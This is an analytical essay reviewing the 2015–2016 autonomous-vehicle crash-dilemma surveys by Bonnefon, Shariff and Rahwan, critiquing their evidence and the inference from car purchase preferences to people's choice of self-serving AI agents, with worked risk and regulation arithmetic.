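# The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles as evidence that people prefer self-protective machines

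## Self-driving cars, crash dilemmas and the inference to AI agents

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car that drives itself, with no human steering at the moment of a crash. The "social dilemma of autonomous vehicles" is the claim that people think a car should let its passenger die if that saves several people outside it, and would like others to own such cars, but would rather not own one themselves. *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) first made this claim, based on online surveys. The claim has since served as evidence for a broader one, that people who can choose an artificial intelligence to act for them will pick one that serves its owner over one that serves everyone.

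The argument starts from an imagined crash. One person is riding alone in an AV down a main road, at the speed limit, when ten people suddenly appear in the car's path, too close for braking to help. The car can stay on course, which kills all ten and leaves the passenger unharmed, or swerve off the road into a barrier, which kills the passenger and leaves the ten unhurt. Bonnefon and colleagues showed some respondents a text close to this one, but without the remark about braking. Other versions have one pedestrian instead of ten, or put the respondent in the passenger's seat. A passenger-sacrifice scenario is any crash in which the car must kill either its passenger or one or more pedestrians.

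Nyholm and Smids (2016) explain in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* why a self-driving car's software needs a rule, set in advance, for what to do when it can't avoid a crash. Cars are heavy and fast, so even one with perfect sensors will sometimes be unable to stop or steer clear when something changes direction in front of it. Handing control back to the person inside often won't help, because people take too long to switch their attention to the road.

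A utilitarian car is programmed to minimise deaths, even if its own passenger dies, so in the scenario above it swerves. A self-protective car is programmed to protect its passenger no matter how many others are harmed, so it stays on course and kills the ten. In moral philosophy, "utilitarian" describes a family of theories about promoting the general good, but in the car literature it means little more than minimising deaths. That rule doesn't always give an answer. It can't decide between one passenger and one pedestrian, for example, because one person dies either way.

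The two cars behave differently only when the passenger's life is at stake. If the car could avoid the ten pedestrians by swerving into a single passer-by instead of a barrier, the utilitarian car would still swerve, but without endangering its owner. Bonnefon and colleagues compare these two crashes to show how difficult it is for a manufacturer to find a rule that is consistent, doesn't outrage the public and doesn't put off buyers. A rule of saving the greater number may please nearly everyone in the passer-by case, but a car that applies it consistently also kills its owner in the barrier case.

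### From the runaway tram to the car

The scenario descends from a thought experiment in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing and executing an innocent man. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet most people would have the driver steer towards the one workman and would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. Foot argued that the driver must injure someone either way, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge, however, would be injuring one person to aid others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid.

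In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) challenged that explanation by giving the decision to a bystander at a switch, who can either let five people die or turn the trolley and kill one. If killing one is worse than letting five die, he should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it clear that he may turn the trolley. She also thought it clear that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients. She used "the trolley problem" to mean the puzzle of why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not.

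Psychologists later used trolley cases to measure people's moral judgments, mostly setting aside the original puzzle. In this approach, which the car researchers call experimental ethics, they show people a choice between one life and several, record how many accept the sacrifice, then vary a detail and see whether the number changes. Bonnefon and colleagues adapted that method to cars.

In the standard trolley cases the person deciding is safe, but in the passenger-sacrifice scenario the respondent may be the one who dies. This difference matters a good deal for the argument about AI, because people may be readier to endorse a sacrifice when somebody else makes it. Thomson had already introduced self-sacrifice to the trolley literature in 2008, with a case that Di Nucci describes in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*. A bystander can do nothing, turn the trolley onto a lone workman,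 or turn it onto himself. Thomson concluded that someone who would not sacrifice himself has no right to sacrifice the workman. Respondents to the car surveys face a related challenge, since those who approve of a rule are also asked whether they would live under it. But the car scenario has no equivalent of the workman, because only the passenger's death can save the pedestrians.

The other change is timing. A bystander at a switch has seconds to decide. Nyholm and Smids point out that people make the morally important decisions about a car much earlier, when they plan how it should respond to a range of possible accidents. The car then carries out the plan. Nyholm and Smids add that no single person makes these decisions, whereas in a trolley case one person always decides on the spot.

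Because the choice of how an AV should act in a crash is made in advance, it can also be a choice about which car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues observe that some of the most pressing questions about AVs make no sense in a typical trolley case, including whether people would buy a utilitarian car and how they expect manufacturers to program one. These questions connect moral psychology to markets, and it is hard to see how trolley experiments alone could have supported any inference about which machines people will own.

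A car buyer chooses a rule in advance, one that will go unused on almost every trip but might, very rarely, lead to a death. In the scenario, the crash is already happening, and the choice is between certainly dying and certainly killing ten people. Nyholm and Smids count this difference in certainty as one of the main ways in which programming a car differs from a trolley case. Another is legal and moral responsibility, which courts and insurers must consider even though philosophers ask their students to set it aside. Bonnefon and his colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios contained no uncertainty and left the matter to later work.

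Some critics doubt that such crashes will happen at all. Nyholm (2023) reviews the dispute in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to carry out a meaningful choice about it. Rebecca Davnall argues that for a car in working order the safest response is always to brake hard and never to veer. Geoff Keeling replies that the cases are useful idealisations, like the ideal gas law, which describes no actual gas exactly. In his view, they help people clarify their priorities and need not predict anything. Keeling's reply seems sound but limited for the present question. An unrealistic crash can still reveal how somebody weighs their own life against the lives of strangers, but it is a poorer guide to what will be on sale, because if real cars hardly ever face the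 choice, manufacturers have little reason to offer it and buyers have little reason to ask for it.

### What kind of choice this is

Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each person gets a higher payoff from the selfish choice than from the cooperative one, whatever everyone else does, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all choose selfishly. Pollution is a standard example. Each factory on a lake saves money by dumping its waste there, whatever the other factories do, but all of them would be better off with a clean lake. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, define the term more loosely, as a conflict between immediate self-interest and the longer-term interest of the group. The car case should be tested against the stricter definition, because it could fail to meet it. Every rider would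 have to be safer in a self-protective car whatever others drive, and every rider would also have to be better off if all cars were utilitarian than if all were self-protective. A survey of moral opinion does not establish either condition, because both are facts about risks and payoffs.

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose when nothing is at stake, and revealed preferences, which are what people choose when they have to live with the consequences. The two often differ, as when a shopper tells an interviewer that she would pay extra for free-range eggs but buys the cheapest box at the store.

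A principal is the person or organisation for whom a machine or agent acts, and a delegate is the machine or agent that the principal chooses or instructs. Someone selling a house is a principal, and the estate agent is the delegate. The buyer of an AV is also a principal, whose delegate only drives. An AI agent is a more general delegate, a program that carries out a task for someone, such as finding a supplier and negotiating the price, without waiting for instructions at each step. In both cases, the principal decides in advance how far the delegate will put the principal's interests ahead of other people's, but the delegate is the one that later acts. This similarity makes the car look like a test case for AI.

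The gap between approval and purchase is the difference between how moral people rate the utilitarian car and how willing they are to buy it for themselves. Much of the later dispute is about the size of this gap. A person can show the gap and still prefer the utilitarian car to the self-protective one. For example, a respondent might give the utilitarian car 90 out of 100 for morality and 60 for willingness to buy, and give the self-protective car 30 for willingness to buy. The gap is 30 points, but this respondent would still rather buy the utilitarian car.

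### The five-step inference

With these terms in hand, the argument from car surveys to AI agents, the five-step inference for short, runs as follows:

1. People judge the utilitarian car to be more moral than the self-protective car.
2. They want other people to have the utilitarian car.
3. For themselves they choose the self-protective car.
4. Sellers supply what buyers choose, so self-protective cars prevail.
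5. People choosing AI agents face the same conflict between their own interest and everyone else's, and they will choose alike.

Steps 3 and 4 are enough to support the forecast that self-protective cars would fill the roads. Steps 1 and 2 add that people would themselves think this outcome worse. If respondents believed that a car ought to put its passenger first, they would be buying what they approve of, and their answers would not show a dilemma. Evidence against step 3 would therefore weaken the forecast. Evidence against step 1 or step 2 would not, but it would remove the reason to find the forecast troubling by people's own standards.

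The first two steps are claims about people's opinions, so asking people is a direct way to test them. The results may still depend on who answers, how the question is worded, and whether respondents picture themselves inside the car or in front of it.

Step 3 is a claim about what people choose, but a survey measures only what they say they would choose, which could mislead in either direction. Respondents can say they would buy the self-sacrificing car without having to buy it, so surveys may make people look more altruistic than they are. But respondents also read about their own violent death right before answering, while a person in a showroom may be thinking about the price and the size of the boot, so surveys may instead understate how many people would buy the car. Experiments in which people lose or gain something real would be better evidence, and actual purchases would be better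 still, provided that buyers knew which rule they were getting.

Evidence for step 4 has to come from what manufacturers build and advertise, what sells, and what the law permits, not from what people think. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, the 2016 version of the research, makes the claim conditionally. If both self-protective and utilitarian cars were on sale, few people would agree to travel in a utilitarian one, though they would like others to. The same article, which Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints with annotations, names consumers, manufacturers and the government as groups that might decide how AVs handle such crashes. Step 4 assumes that consumers decide. It fails if regulators impose one rule on every car, or if manufacturers sell a single program and never mention it.

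Step 5 is an argument by analogy that Bonnefon and his co-authors did not make; their conclusions concern cars and the regulation of cars. It assumes that AI agents present the same conflict as cars and that people respond to it in the same way, and each assumption needs separate support. Whether the conflict is the same depends on what the agent does. A program that sorts its owner's photographs has nobody to harm, while one that bargains for its owner can gain only what the other side gives up, at least where price is the only issue. The most direct evidence of whether people choose alike would come from experiments in which they instruct a machine to divide money or negotiate for them, and from records of which agents people adopt. The car surveys are relevant to Step 5 only to the extent that the two choices are alike. The conclusion could also be true even if the car evidence is worthless,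 since people might pick self-serving agents for reasons unrelated to how they feel about crashes.

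## The six surveys of 2015

The evidence for the first three steps comes from six online surveys, which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) describe in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They ran the surveys between June and November 2015 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All 1,928 respondents lived in the United States, and each earned 25 cents. Every survey ended with an easy question about the crash, such as how many pedestrians were on the road. The researchers dropped anyone who got it wrong, typically about a tenth of each survey's sample.

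Three of the six are almost certainly surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues had already reported in their 2015 paper under different numbers. The designs match, and the drop from 913 respondents in the earlier versions, which excluded nobody, to 825 in the later ones is about what one would expect from the attention check. The 2015 paper gives the wording of the scenarios and questions, most of which is missing from the short article in *Science*. The table sets out the six designs, using the earlier paper to fill in details of Studies 1, 4 and 5.

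| Study | Respondents | What the researchers varied | What respondents judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether the respondent or a stranger is in the car | The more moral action; the right program for such cars, and the likely one |
| 2 | 451 | The number of pedestrians: 1, 2, 5, 20 or 100 | Whether cars should sacrifice the passenger, and whether they will |
| 3 | 259 | Whether the respondent rides alone, with a co-worker or with a family member | The morality of the sacrifice; the likelihood of buying each of two cars |
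| 4 | 267 | 1 or 10 pedestrians; whether swerving kills the passenger or a bystander | The morality of several programs; comfort with them in other people's cars; willingness to buy them |
| 5 | 376 | 1 or 10 pedestrians; a human driver or an algorithm; the respondent or a stranger in the car | The morality of the sacrifice; whether the law should require it |
| 6 | 393 | Whether the respondent rides alone, with a family member or with their child | Whether government should require the sacrifice; the likelihood of buying a car with and without such a rule |

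### Approval of the sacrifice

In Study 1, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for the car to kill its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians (95% confidence interval, 69% to 82%). They then rated the morally best program on a slider from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimize casualties), and the median was 85. They were less sure that manufacturers would build such cars. Only 67% expected an AV to sacrifice its passenger, and the median rating for the likely program was 70.

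The median of 85 understates how much respondents disagreed. In the 2015 version of this survey, Bonnefon and colleagues reported means, which convert on the 0–100 scale to 74 for how cars should be programmed and 58 for how respondents expected them to be programmed. A mean of 74, 11 points below the median, implies that some respondents put the slider well towards protecting the passenger.

Study 2 varied the number of pedestrians who could be saved. When the sacrifice would save only one, 23% of respondents approved. Approval rose with the number, was strong once five people could be saved, and eventually reached about the level of Study 1. In *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the original data and found opinion close to evenly divided when there were two pedestrians.

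The 23% shows that most respondents would spare the passenger when the numbers are equal. It doesn't show opposition to the utilitarian car, because the utilitarian rule favors neither choice when one life is weighed against one. Li and colleagues attribute the preference to the pedestrian having broken the law by stepping into the road. That is a guess, since the scenario describes only a pedestrian who suddenly appears ahead. Respondents may equally have felt that a car should not sacrifice its own passenger, or that it should stay on course unless there is a good reason to swerve. With two pedestrians, swerving would save one life on balance, so a strict utilitarian would approve, but only about half of the respondents did. The public's rule in these surveys is therefore something like "sacrifice the passenger if it saves several people", which is weaker than the utilitarian car's rule.

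Respondents approved less of sacrificing the car's passengers when they imagined other people riding with them, but on average they still approved. In Study 3, some respondents imagined riding alone towards ten pedestrians, and others imagined riding with a co-worker or a family member towards twenty, which kept the ratio of deaths at one to ten. By Li and colleagues' count, 78% of those riding alone chose the sacrifice. Respondents who imagined a family member aboard rated the sacrifice as less moral than those riding alone did, but their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, with a confidence interval of 54 to 66.

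In the 2015 version of Study 5, Bonnefon and colleagues asked some respondents to imagine themselves in the car and others to imagine a stranger of the same sex. They found no detectable difference in how moral the two groups thought the sacrifice was, so the ratings don't support the idea that people approve of it because they picture someone else making it. The ratings depended only on the number of lives saved, not on whether a human driver or an algorithm made the decision. The median rating in the 2016 article was about 70 for both.

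Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, object to how the researchers measured morality. Swerving and staying were at opposite ends of a single slider, so a score of 70 could come from someone who thinks swerving is admirable and staying is tolerable, or from someone who thinks both are dreadful but swerving is slightly less so. Martin and colleagues used a separate scale for each action in their own experiments. Their objection is fair as it applies to how strongly people hold the view, but it does little to weaken step 1 of the inference, which needs only that people rank the utilitarian car above the self-protective one. A single slider can show that ranking. For crashes in which at least five pedestrians would die, step 1 looks secure among these respondents.

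### Which car they would buy

Study 3 is the best evidence for step 3, because its respondents rated both cars. They rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy a utilitarian car, which minimises casualties, and a self-protective car, which protects its passengers even if it kills ten or twenty pedestrians. With a family member aboard, the median was 19 for the utilitarian car and 50 for the self-protective car. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance if people were indifferent between the two.

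Bonnefon and colleagues call the median of 50 low. Many respondents were not interested in buying either car. The surveys also asked how likely people were to buy an AV of any kind the next time they bought a new car. In Li and colleagues' breakdown by sex, the average answers range from 2.4 to 3.6, below the midpoint of 4 on what appears to be a seven-point scale. Some of the reluctance to buy a utilitarian car is reluctance to buy any self-driving car, so the comparison between the two cars is more informative than the low score of either.

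The preference for the self-protective car seems to hold only when respondents imagine a second person on board. The medians of 19 and 50 come from people who imagined a family member beside them, and the article's text gives no matching medians for lone riders. Its graph does show average ratings for all three groups. In a review of the obstacles to AV adoption, *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, Kahl (2021) reads that graph as showing a slight preference for the utilitarian car among people who imagined riding alone.

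Kahl was reading averages off a chart, and each group had fewer than a hundred people if the researchers divided the sample evenly, so a slight preference could easily be noise. Li and colleagues don't settle the matter, since they break down the moral choices by travelling companion but not the purchase ratings. Still, nothing in the published article shows lone riders preferring the self-protective car, let alone by 31 points. Lone riders do show a gap between approval and purchase, as Kahl notes that willingness to buy the utilitarian car fell well short of agreement with its morality. But a buyer can show that gap and still like the utilitarian car better than the alternative, as in the earlier example of the buyer with scores of 90, 60 and 30.

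Kahl points out that most cars carry only a driver, citing European figures that put average occupancy well below 1.5 people. A fuller car would also face the dilemma less often, because sacrificing four occupants is justified on utilitarian grounds only if the car would otherwise kill more than four people. The condition with the clear result in Study 3 is thus the less common one on the road, which may limit how widely that result applies. But people buy a car for many trips. A parent who commutes alone all week and drives the children on Saturday may well choose the car with Saturday in mind, and preferences in the family condition would then decide the purchase.

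It is also doubtful that the family result is about self-interest. The respondent would die in the crash whether alone or accompanied. In the family condition, somebody they love would die too, and the number of pedestrians is doubled. Refusing to buy a car that would kill one's daughter is partiality, and most people would not call it selfish. The motive may not matter for predicting sales, but it matters quite a lot for the claim that people want machines to serve *them*, because on Kahl's reading the people with only themselves to protect were the ones who didn't favour the protective machine.

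### The 100 points

In Study 4, respondents divided 100 points among several programs for the car, once by how moral each program was, once by how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and once by how willing they were to buy a car with it. The program that always swerves, killing the passenger to save ten pedestrians, received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for willingness to buy.

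Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that people welcome self-sacrificing cars on the road "without actually wanting to buy one for themselves". Whether 33 points supports that depends on how many programs respondents divided the 100 points among. If there were two, the typical respondent gave the other program about twice as many points. The *Science* article mentions only "different types of algorithms", but in the 2015 paper Bonnefon and colleagues list three: always stay, always swerve, and choose at random between the two. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the same three options.

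Someone with no preference among the three programs would give each about 33 points. The median respondent therefore treated the self-sacrificing car as an average option and did not reject it. The median share doesn't establish how much people favored the self-protective car, which always stays on course, because the remaining 67 points could have gone mostly to that car, mostly to the random car, or equally to both. Points for the random car are hard to interpret, since it kills its passenger half the time and nobody intent on their own safety should want it. When the researchers first reported this experiment, they described would-be buyers as "split" among the three cars, which seems right.

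The scores in the 50s look stronger by the same standard, because a program that gets half of the points when there are three to choose from is a clear favourite. Respondents therefore favoured the utilitarian car as a moral choice and as a car for other people, but it lost its lead when they thought about buying one. This is good evidence for step 2, that people want others to have the utilitarian car, and modest evidence that they want it less for themselves. In the 2015 analysis, the difference between buying the car and having others drive it was statistically significant at p = .03, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about three times in a hundred if the question had no effect on the answers.

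The 2016 article reports a smaller p-value, p < .001, for a different comparison, between willingness to buy a car that kills its passenger to save ten people and willingness to buy one that swerves into a bystander to save ten. The second car received many points on all three questions, including purchase. People were evidently willing to own a car that kills one person to save ten if that person was a bystander. This shows that their reluctance was about the passenger's death and rules out a general dislike of cars that weigh lives. But both cars swerve, so the comparison doesn't show that buyers would choose one that stays on course.

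### How the conclusion grew firmer

In 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues subtitled their paper *Are We Ready for Utilitarian Cars?* and concluded that, on the whole, people were. They wrote that respondents were "generally comfortable with utilitarian AVs", to some extent even when the car would sacrifice its owner. Respondents wanted such cars for others more than for themselves, which Bonnefon and colleagues recognized as the signature of a social dilemma but presented as a qualification. By June 2016, they had moved the dilemma into the title, and they wrote in the abstract that participants would prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers at all costs.

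The researchers added Studies 2, 3 and 6 between the two papers. Study 2 has no reported question about buying, and Study 6 did not offer a self-protective car. The firmer claim therefore depends heavily on Study 3, particularly on the participants who imagined a relative in the next seat.

Press coverage stated the claim even more strongly. In the MIT News article *Driverless cars*, Rahwan said that "everybody wants their own car to protect them at all costs". BuzzFeed News's *Why Self-Driving Cars Will Favor The Lives Of Passengers Over Pedestrians* reported that 81% of respondents would choose a car that kept its passengers safe in any situation. The text of the *Science* article gives no such percentage and reports the purchase results as ratings and shares of points. In the same MIT News article, Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who wrote a commentary on the research for *Science*,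 agreed with the researchers that this is a social dilemma and said they had shown "a deep ambivalence". The median of 33 points, out of 100 divided among three options, supports Greene's description much better than Rahwan's claim about everybody.

### Requiring the sacrifice by law

If each buyer is tempted to free-ride on the restraint of others, the usual remedy is to take the choice away. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of school immunisation requirements, which some parents resist because they would rather leave a perceived risk to other people's children. Studies 5 and 6 tested whether people would accept the same remedy for cars.

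In Study 5, respondents gave the sacrifice a median of 70 for morality, but their average agreement with a law requiring it stayed below the midpoint of a 0–100 scale in every version. Agreement was highest for an algorithm that saves ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46. Science News reported the average as 40.

Respondents were more willing to impose legal requirements on algorithms than on human drivers. Bonnefon and colleagues had suggested reasons for this in 2015: a computer can calculate instantly and without emotion, and can be relied on to obey, whereas a law ordering people to kill themselves would raise serious ethical problems. But the extra willingness came mostly from respondents who imagined someone else in the car. Among those who imagined themselves in it, whether the law applied to a person or a machine made no detectable difference. This is a more specific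 sign of self-concern than the headline figures, and it appeared in attitudes to law but not in moral judgments.

However, a low score for legal enforcement doesn't necessarily mean that people are selfish. Many people admire someone who gives a kidney to a stranger but would be horrified by a law that made it compulsory. Respondents who rated the sacrifice at 70 and the law at 40 may have been making the same distinction, and their two ratings would then be consistent.

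In Study 6, respondents imagined riding alone, with a family member or with their child, and said whether government had a duty to impose rules that minimise casualties. Even those who imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians were on balance against such a duty, with a confidence interval of 36 to 48. Respondents then rated how likely they were to consider buying an AV with and without such rules. The median was 21 with the rules and 59 without them.

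Bonnefon and colleagues rightly call this gap huge, statistically speaking, but it is between a regulated car and an unregulated one, which wasn't defined as self-protective. As MIT News puts it, an unregulated car could presumably have any kind of programming, so respondents had to supply the rule themselves. Some may have assumed that it would save them. Others may have disliked the idea of government deciding such things, or may not have thought about what an unregulated car would do in a crash, since the question gave them little reason to. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a third car, one that the government required to protect its passengers. If respondents had also rejected that car, their objection would have been to regulation itself.

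The scores are weak evidence that leaving the rule unstated helped. The unregulated car in Study 6 scored 59, while the car in Study 3 that explicitly protected its passengers scored 50. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions differ, but it does not support the idea that buyers want a promise of protection, and they may prefer not to hear about the rule.

The article is best known for the conclusion Bonnefon and colleagues draw from these two studies, that regulation may be both necessary and counterproductive. They expect few people to ride in utilitarian cars if self-protective ones are also on sale, so regulation may be needed. But buyers who face a utilitarian rule might stay with ordinary cars. The researchers cite an estimate that AVs could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. A rule that matters only in very rare crashes could therefore cause more deaths by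 slowing sales than it prevents in those crashes, though an opinion survey can't test this prediction about future sales and deaths.

"The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles" describes the gap in Study 6 as reflecting public feeling at the very start of a new issue, with no guarantee that it would persist, and closes by saying that opinion and social pressure may well shift. In 2015 the researchers had even thought that social norms might soon form in favour of utilitarian cars, despite self-interest.

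### Limits of the sample and the questions

Nobody in these surveys bought anything. Respondents earned 25 cents whether they put the slider at 5 or at 95, and no AV was on sale to compare with the one in the scenario. The questions left out price, insurance, comfort and overall safety record, so respondents could judge the car only by its crash rule. Stated preferences like these can show that people dislike a feature when asked about it, but not how much they would pay to avoid it or whether they would accept it in exchange for a lower price.

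Asking the same people about morality and about buying may also have widened the gap between their answers. Someone who has just said which car is more moral may take a question about which car they would buy as a cue to answer differently. In the 2015 version of Study 4, the researchers shuffled the order of the questions for each respondent. This guards against one question always influencing the next, but respondents could still notice the contrast between the two.

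The certainty of death in the scenario is a more serious difficulty. Respondents in Study 3 rated a car that would kill them and a relative in the crash they had just read about, whereas a real buyer faces only a minute chance of such a crash. Bonnefon and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty their scenarios left out with an AV that could avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, where the passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. People who refuse certain death might still accept a somewhat higher risk to themselves, but we can't tell from the surveys whether they would.

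The surveys also did not ask respondents about blame, although "The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles" raises the question of whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of a manufacturer's moral algorithm would be to blame for the harm it causes. Someone who gives the self-protective car 50 out of 100 on a slider might hesitate to buy it if doing so made them answerable for ten deaths.

The respondents were Mechanical Turk workers. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that these workers are not necessarily representative of Americans, but add that studies in experimental ethics rely on them and get robust results. According to Li and colleagues' tables, about 42% of respondents across the five surveys they reanalysed were 28 or younger and only about 11% were over 50, a much smaller share than in the adult population. Li and colleagues count 212 people in Study 3, compared with 259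 in the original article.

Younger people and men were more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, and the researchers adjusted their analyses for age and sex. In most of the surveys, the over-50s were the least willing to buy any kind of AV, so a sample with more older people would probably have given lower purchase ratings. It is less clear whether the gap between the utilitarian car and the self-protective one would have changed, since people who want neither car can still care strongly about which one their neighbours drive. All the respondents considered the crash from the perspective of someone in the car. Martin and colleagues think this may have biased the answers, since people who buy cars are also pedestrians.

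## Whether the answers describe a social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues call their purchase results the "classic signature of a social dilemma". That description is right only if both of Dawes's conditions hold: each rider is better off in a self-protective car whatever cars others use, and everyone is better off if all cars are utilitarian than if all are self-protective.

The two-player version of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) summarise its payoffs as T > R > P > S. A player gets T for being selfish while the other cooperates and S for cooperating while the other is selfish. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both are selfish. The paper also gives an example with four owners, who each program a car either to hit a wall, which endangers the driver, or to carry on towards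 five pedestrians. Each owner gets 8 points if all four choose to carry on and 16 if all four choose the wall. If only one chooses the wall, that owner gets 4 and the other three get 12 each.

De Melo and colleagues chose these points to produce a dilemma. In their own experiments they attached no payoffs to the choices, partly because they doubted that money is an appropriate reward in decisions about human life.

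Bonnefon and colleagues didn't measure payoffs either. They write that people "seem to agree that everyone would be better off" with utilitarian cars, but they asked about attitudes. Someone can think a rule is right without expecting to gain from it. To establish the two conditions, they would have needed to know how each rule changes people's chances of dying.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a million people all ride in AVs and all walk near traffic, in equal amounts. Each rider has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a crash that forces a choice between their own life and the lives of ten pedestrians, so the population faces one such crash every ten years on average.

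If all cars are self-protective, each of these crashes kills ten people, and each person's yearly risk of dying this way is 1 in a million. If all cars are utilitarian, each crash kills one person, and the yearly risk is 1 in 10 million. The table gives the risk for one owner in all four situations, from best to worst.

| The owner's car | Everyone else's cars | The owner's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
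| Self-protective | Utilitarian | Zero |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 0.1 in a million |
| Self-protective | Self-protective | 1 in a million |
| Utilitarian | Self-protective | 1.1 in a million |

The order is T, R, P, S, so the risks in this example form a social dilemma. An owner who switches to self-protection removes a risk of 1 in 10 million from themselves and adds about 1 in a trillion to the risk of each of the million other people, so the switch causes ten times as many expected deaths as it prevents. If everyone switches, everyone's risk is ten times what it was before.

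The temptation is very small, though. US agencies value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million when they assess safety rules. At $10 million, removing a 1 in 10 million annual risk of death is worth a dollar a year. A buyer who valued the risk this way would be unlikely to choose a car because of it.

The table also counts only the owner's survival, and people may care about more than that. In the example, an owner who gives a stranger's life more than a tenth of the weight of their own would prefer to keep the utilitarian car. If most owners were like that, there would be no dilemma even though the risks were the same, because few would want the selfish option. The surveys give some evidence of how people weigh strangers against themselves. On Kahl's reading of the graph for Study 3, respondents who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the utilitarian car, as one would expect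 of people above that threshold.

### Where the conditions fail

With one pedestrian in each crash instead of ten, one person dies either way, so the yearly risk of death is 1 in 10 million whether all cars spare their passengers or all cars sacrifice them. Nobody would be better off if all cars sacrificed their passengers. Each owner would still gain by switching to a self-protective car, but that would only move the risk onto other people. The 23% approval in Study 2 for sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian therefore fits these payoffs quite well.

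The second condition also fails for a person who rides but never walks near traffic. Their risk from these crashes is zero if all cars are self-protective and 1 in 10 million if all are utilitarian. They would rather all cars were self-protective, and they aren't mistaken about their own interest.

Almost everyone sometimes walks near cars, but some people may walk too little to gain from universal utilitarian cars. Someone who rides as much as the average person gains only if they walk more than a tenth as much as the average person. That threshold is easy to meet, but it rises as the groups of pedestrians get smaller. If the typical crash threatened two pedestrians, the threshold would be half the average, and many people who drive everywhere might fall below it.

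Whether there is a social dilemma depends on how many pedestrians a typical crash would threaten and on how people divide their time between riding and walking. Respondents could have given the same answers, rating the sacrifice as moral and the car as unattractive, whether they faced a social dilemma or were habitual drivers who approved of a rule that would leave them worse off.

### Whether a utilitarian law would cost lives

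Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a law requiring utilitarian cars might cause more deaths by delaying AVs than it prevented. In the example, switching from all self-protective to all utilitarian cars saves 0.9 lives per million people a year. By the federal count, about 41,000 people died on US roads in 2023, or roughly 120 per million. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a 2014 forecast that AVs could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. If AVs reduced deaths by 90%, they would save 108 lives per million a year. A one-year delay in a complete switch to AVs would then lead to as many deaths as the utilitarian rule would prevent in 120 years.

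A law might instead put some people off AVs permanently. The next table shows how large a fall in AV use would cancel out the lives saved by the rule, assuming that both benefits grow in proportion to use.

| Assumed cut in road deaths from AVs | Lives saved per million people a year | Fall in AV use that cancels the rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 108 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 60 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 12 | 7% |

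In Study 6, the median likelihood of considering an AV fell by almost two thirds with regulation. These were slider ratings, not sales, but if even a twentieth of that fall showed up in sales, AV use would drop by about 3%, and the law would cause more deaths than it prevented unless AVs were only slightly safer than human drivers. The example also overstates the law's benefit. Applied to the whole United States, it implies more than 30 forced choices a year with ten pedestrians in each, which is surely far too many. With fewer such crashes, the rule would save fewer lives, and a smaller fall in AV use would be enough to cancel out that benefit.

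The arithmetic therefore supports the warning, provided that buyers would stay away, but it also makes staying away look like a bad decision. The utilitarian rule raises an owner's risk of death by 0.1 in a million a year. If AVs cut road deaths by 90% and owners received only a tenth of the average benefit, with the rest going to other road users, the owners' risk would still fall by about 11 in a million, roughly a hundred times the risk the rule adds. A purely self-interested buyer would like the self-protective AV best, but would choose the utilitarian AV over driving themselves.

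The article's two claims thus depend on different kinds of buyer. The social dilemma depends on people who notice a tiny personal advantage and act on it, while the delay depends on people so disturbed by the idea of a car that might kill them that they give up a much larger advantage. Bonnefon and colleagues seem to have expected the second kind, since they predicted that the "emotional saliency" of these crashes would lead people to give the crashes disproportionate weight in their decisions. That is plausible, but this fear might fade as people get used to the cars, whereas the temptation to free-ride would remain.

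The possibility of delay also makes it less clear which cars are "utilitarian". Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, points out that a clever utilitarian might recommend cars that save their owners if that persuaded enough people to stop driving themselves and so reduced deaths overall.

### One rule for every car

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's 2017 article, *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argues for a mandatory ethics setting that is the same for everybody over a personal one that lets owners choose how their cars behave in a crash. The personal setting has an obvious appeal in a society whose members disagree about ethics. According to Nyholm, Jason Millar thinks a car should act as a proxy for its owner's moral outlook.

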